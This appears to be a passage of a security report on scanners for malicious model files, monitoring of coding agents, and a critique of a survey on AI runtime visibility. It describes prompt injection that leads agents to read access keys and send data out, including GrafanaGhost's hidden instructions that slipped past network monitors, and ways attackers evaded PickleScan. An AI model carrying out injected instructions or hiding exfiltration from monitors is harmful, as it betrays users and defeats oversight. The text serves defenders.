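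Tools can now produce these lists automatically. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) used a generator from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The generator collects a model's description, licence and configuration from its public page and records the model as a component in CycloneDX, a common SBOM format. The record depends on what the publisher wrote on that page. It can help a team find every system that uses a particular model, but it does not show whether the model file contains malicious code.

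Model scanners check the file itself. They are most needed for pickle files, which can run code as they load. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. In 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of a sample that included older repositories, so newer models seem to use pickle much less.

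Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 706 harmless files and nine malicious ones. Most of the harmless files were popular models for which Hugging Face had no scan result.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Seven of the nine malicious files were packaged in unusual ways, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not scan any of them. PickleScan flagged the other two, ModelScan passed both as safe, and Fickling failed to read them. The harmless files were also hard to classify, because they included 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe. All of ModelScan's false alarms came from those 21 files.

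Earlier tests also found gaps in model scanners. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan failed to flag nine malicious models, five of them because they called functions missing from its list of dangerous ones. Digregorio and colleagues found that PickleScan labelled all their test attacks "not a pickle", including one that contained a malicious pickle. According to Orca, attackers got malicious models on Hugging Face past PickleScan in 2025 by compressing them in a format it was not designed to handle.

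These scanners classify a file mainly by the names of the functions it imports. Some harmless image-recognition models need a function called getattr, which looks up part of an object, but attacks can use it too, so a scanner can't flag every use without raising false alarms or allow every use without missing attacks. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, traces what the file would do with each function, without running it. A language model then checks whether that behavior looks like normal loading. In their benchmark of 1,051 files, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers designed some of the benchmark's attacks themselves. Attackers who know how DITTO works may also try to mislead its language model with text in the file.

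When malicious files are rare, even a scanner with a low false-positive rate raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company scans 10,000 model files, ten of them malicious. A scanner that catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.7% of the rest raises about 80 alerts, and one in eight is real. At PickleScan's false-positive rate of 25.4%, the ten malicious files would be among more than 2,500 alerts.

### Recognising an attack on an agent

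Security teams also watch running systems for signs of an attack, using endpoint monitors. These programs record activity on a machine, such as which programs start and which program started them. One of the most useful warning signs is a web server starting a shell, a program for entering operating-system commands. An online shop's web server rarely needs to do this, so it often means an intruder has got in.

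A coding agent starts shells all day to run tests, install packages or search files. An alarm for each new shell would sound hundreds of times, and the security team would soon turn it off. Agents also fetch unfamiliar web pages and send databases queries that no programmer wrote in advance, so alarms for those actions have the same problem.

To tell the cases apart, the team needs a second log from the agent framework. It should record each tool request from the model, the user's instruction, and the documents or web pages that the agent had read. If the framework numbers every request and passes the number to the shell, the team can match the two logs. The table compares four invented cases in which a shell starts.

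| Case | Request from the model in the agent's log | What happened just before | What the shell does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a web server | No such log | A stranger sent a web request | Contacts an unknown address |
| Normal work by an agent | Yes | A user asked the agent to fix a failing test | Runs the test |
| Prompt injection | Yes | The agent read a stranger's web page | Reads an access key and contacts an unknown address |
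| Attack on the framework's code | None | A stranger sent a request to the framework | Contacts an unknown address |

The endpoint monitor records almost the same event in all four cases. The attack on the framework is detectable because the shell started without a request from the model. The prompt injection is harder to detect because the model did output a request for the command. Someone has to compare the command with the user's instruction, and there is sometimes a good reason for an agent to do something the user did not mention.

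The agent's log also has to be kept on another machine. On one of VulnCheck's decoys, the attacker turned off the activity log, and an intruder who controls the framework could also write false entries. Detailed logs are also a risk, because they can contain customers' data and passwords the agent has read.

### What filters and monitors can miss

Orca writes that newer attacks on AI infrastructure "bypass the egress controls and detection systems most organizations still rely on". Egress controls restrict the data that leaves a network. One of Orca's examples is GrafanaGhost, which the security company Noma disclosed in April 2026. Grafana is a tool for displaying data, and hidden instructions made its AI assistant send information out by requesting an image from an outside address. In network monitoring, the request looked like the assistant's ordinary activity. Grafana has since fixed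 the problem.

Attacks on framework code can be just as hard to detect. Several Langflow flaws let an attacker run Python inside the server's process. That code can read the server's access keys without starting another program, so a monitor that watches for new programs won't detect it. A network filter could find Python code in the incoming request, but legitimate Langflow users send Python too.

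However, ordinary endpoint monitors look for much of what intruders did after breaking into the Langflow decoys, such as downloading programs and mining cryptocurrency. These monitors may therefore miss a break-in but detect what follows, though an intruder who only wants the access keys could have left by then.

GrafanaGhost shows that an attack can get past these defences, but not how often attacks do. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same monitors on many known attacks and a large amount of ordinary agent work, then count the missed attacks and the false alarms. If they didn't count false alarms, a monitor that flagged every shell would get a perfect score.

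Many network filters also let attacks through because of how companies set them up. In a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 17% of respondents had set their web application firewall, which filters incoming web requests, to block attacks on applications automatically. The main reason for not doing so, according to the Alliance's *Proof is the Application Security Bottleneck* (2026), was that the firewall has too little information about the application to block requests safely.

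### The survey of 902 security professionals

The same survey produced a widely reported figure on AI monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026) states that 82% of organisations "cannot see AI runtime behavior in real time". Miggo Security, which sells monitoring and protection for running applications, commissioned the survey. The Cloud Security Alliance's *State of Modern Application & AI Agent Security Survey* (2026) describes it as a voluntary online questionnaire of 26 questions, held in January 2026 with a prize draw. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

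Help Net Security's *Known vulnerabilities behind most application security incidents* reports on a survey that asked respondents which option "best describes" their visibility into the behaviour of AI components in running applications. Half chose "fully auditable after an incident", another quarter chose partial or incomplete logging, and fewer than one in five chose real-time visibility. Lacking real-time visibility is a real weakness when an attacker can steal keys within minutes, but most of the 82% who did not choose that option said they could fully reconstruct an incident afterwards. The answers describe what respondents believed, since nobody tested their logs.

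The headline about the 24-hour patch window is much weaker. It suggests that companies have more incidents if they take longer than a day to fix serious flaws. The survey's own figures do not show a steady increase:

| Usual time to fix serious flaws | Share of respondents | Had an incident from a known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 9% | 77% |
| 1 to 3 days | 39% | 64% |
| 4 to 7 days | 35% | 97% |

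The press release compares the 97% with the 77% incident rate among companies that met the 24-hour window, but it omits the lower rate, 64%, among companies that took one to three days. Miggo Security's *The Patch Gap Is Breaking Application Security in 2026* (2026) gives the rate for all respondents as 80%. Since the fastest group is only 9% of respondents, the rate among everyone else must also be about 80%, roughly three percentage points above the fastest group's. That group has only about 81 people, so its figure would be uncertain by roughly nine points even in a random sample.

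The larger gap between 64% and 97% does not show that slow patching causes incidents either. Big companies have more software to patch and more systems to attack, so they may both patch more slowly and have more incidents. Some companies may have started patching within a day because of an incident, so the fastest group's figure would include incidents from before they sped up. Companies with good monitoring also notice more incidents. And the survey asked about usual patching times, not how long the flaw behind each incident had been open. The long series of attacks on old Langflow flaws suggests that faster patching does prevent some attacks, but measuring how many would require the dates of each fix and each break-in at the same companies.

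In the survey, 73% said they would adopt "virtual patching", which blocks attacks on a flaw without changing the code. That figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the question described a product that reliably blocks attacks with few false alarms, and few security managers would refuse that. The answers about daily work are more informative. When investigating a possible risk in a running system, 54% said their biggest challenge was telling real threats from findings that nobody could exploit, and only 4% said it was a shortage of staff or skills. These answers are consistent with the tests of SBOMs and scanners.

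### Problems that other software shares

Most of these problems are not specific to AI. Churakova and colleagues drew most of their container images at random, and the projects Zhou and colleagues studied were not, as a group, related to AI. Any company that rents cloud machines by the hour can lose track of them. AI teams probably have more trouble with component lists because they rely heavily on Python and use large images, but a team building an online shop in Python would have much the same trouble.

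Model files resemble office documents with macros, small programs that run when someone opens the file. Security software has had to separate useful macros from malicious ones for decades. The safest solution is for a team to refuse pickle files, just as a company can refuse documents with macros.

Agents are the most unusual case, but they resemble build servers, which compile and test new code. Both start shells and download packages all day. Security teams isolate build servers and give them few access keys instead of trying to judge every command. They can do the same with agents, but an agent often needs access to email or customer records to be useful, and text from a stranger can change what it does with that access.

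Monitoring is easier when an agent has a narrow job. If an agent only answers questions about invoices, the team can remove its ability to start a shell and treat any attempt to start one as an attack. A general coding agent needs the shell, but it can work in a container that holds no production keys and connects only to approved addresses. Attempts to reach other addresses are then rare enough to investigate.
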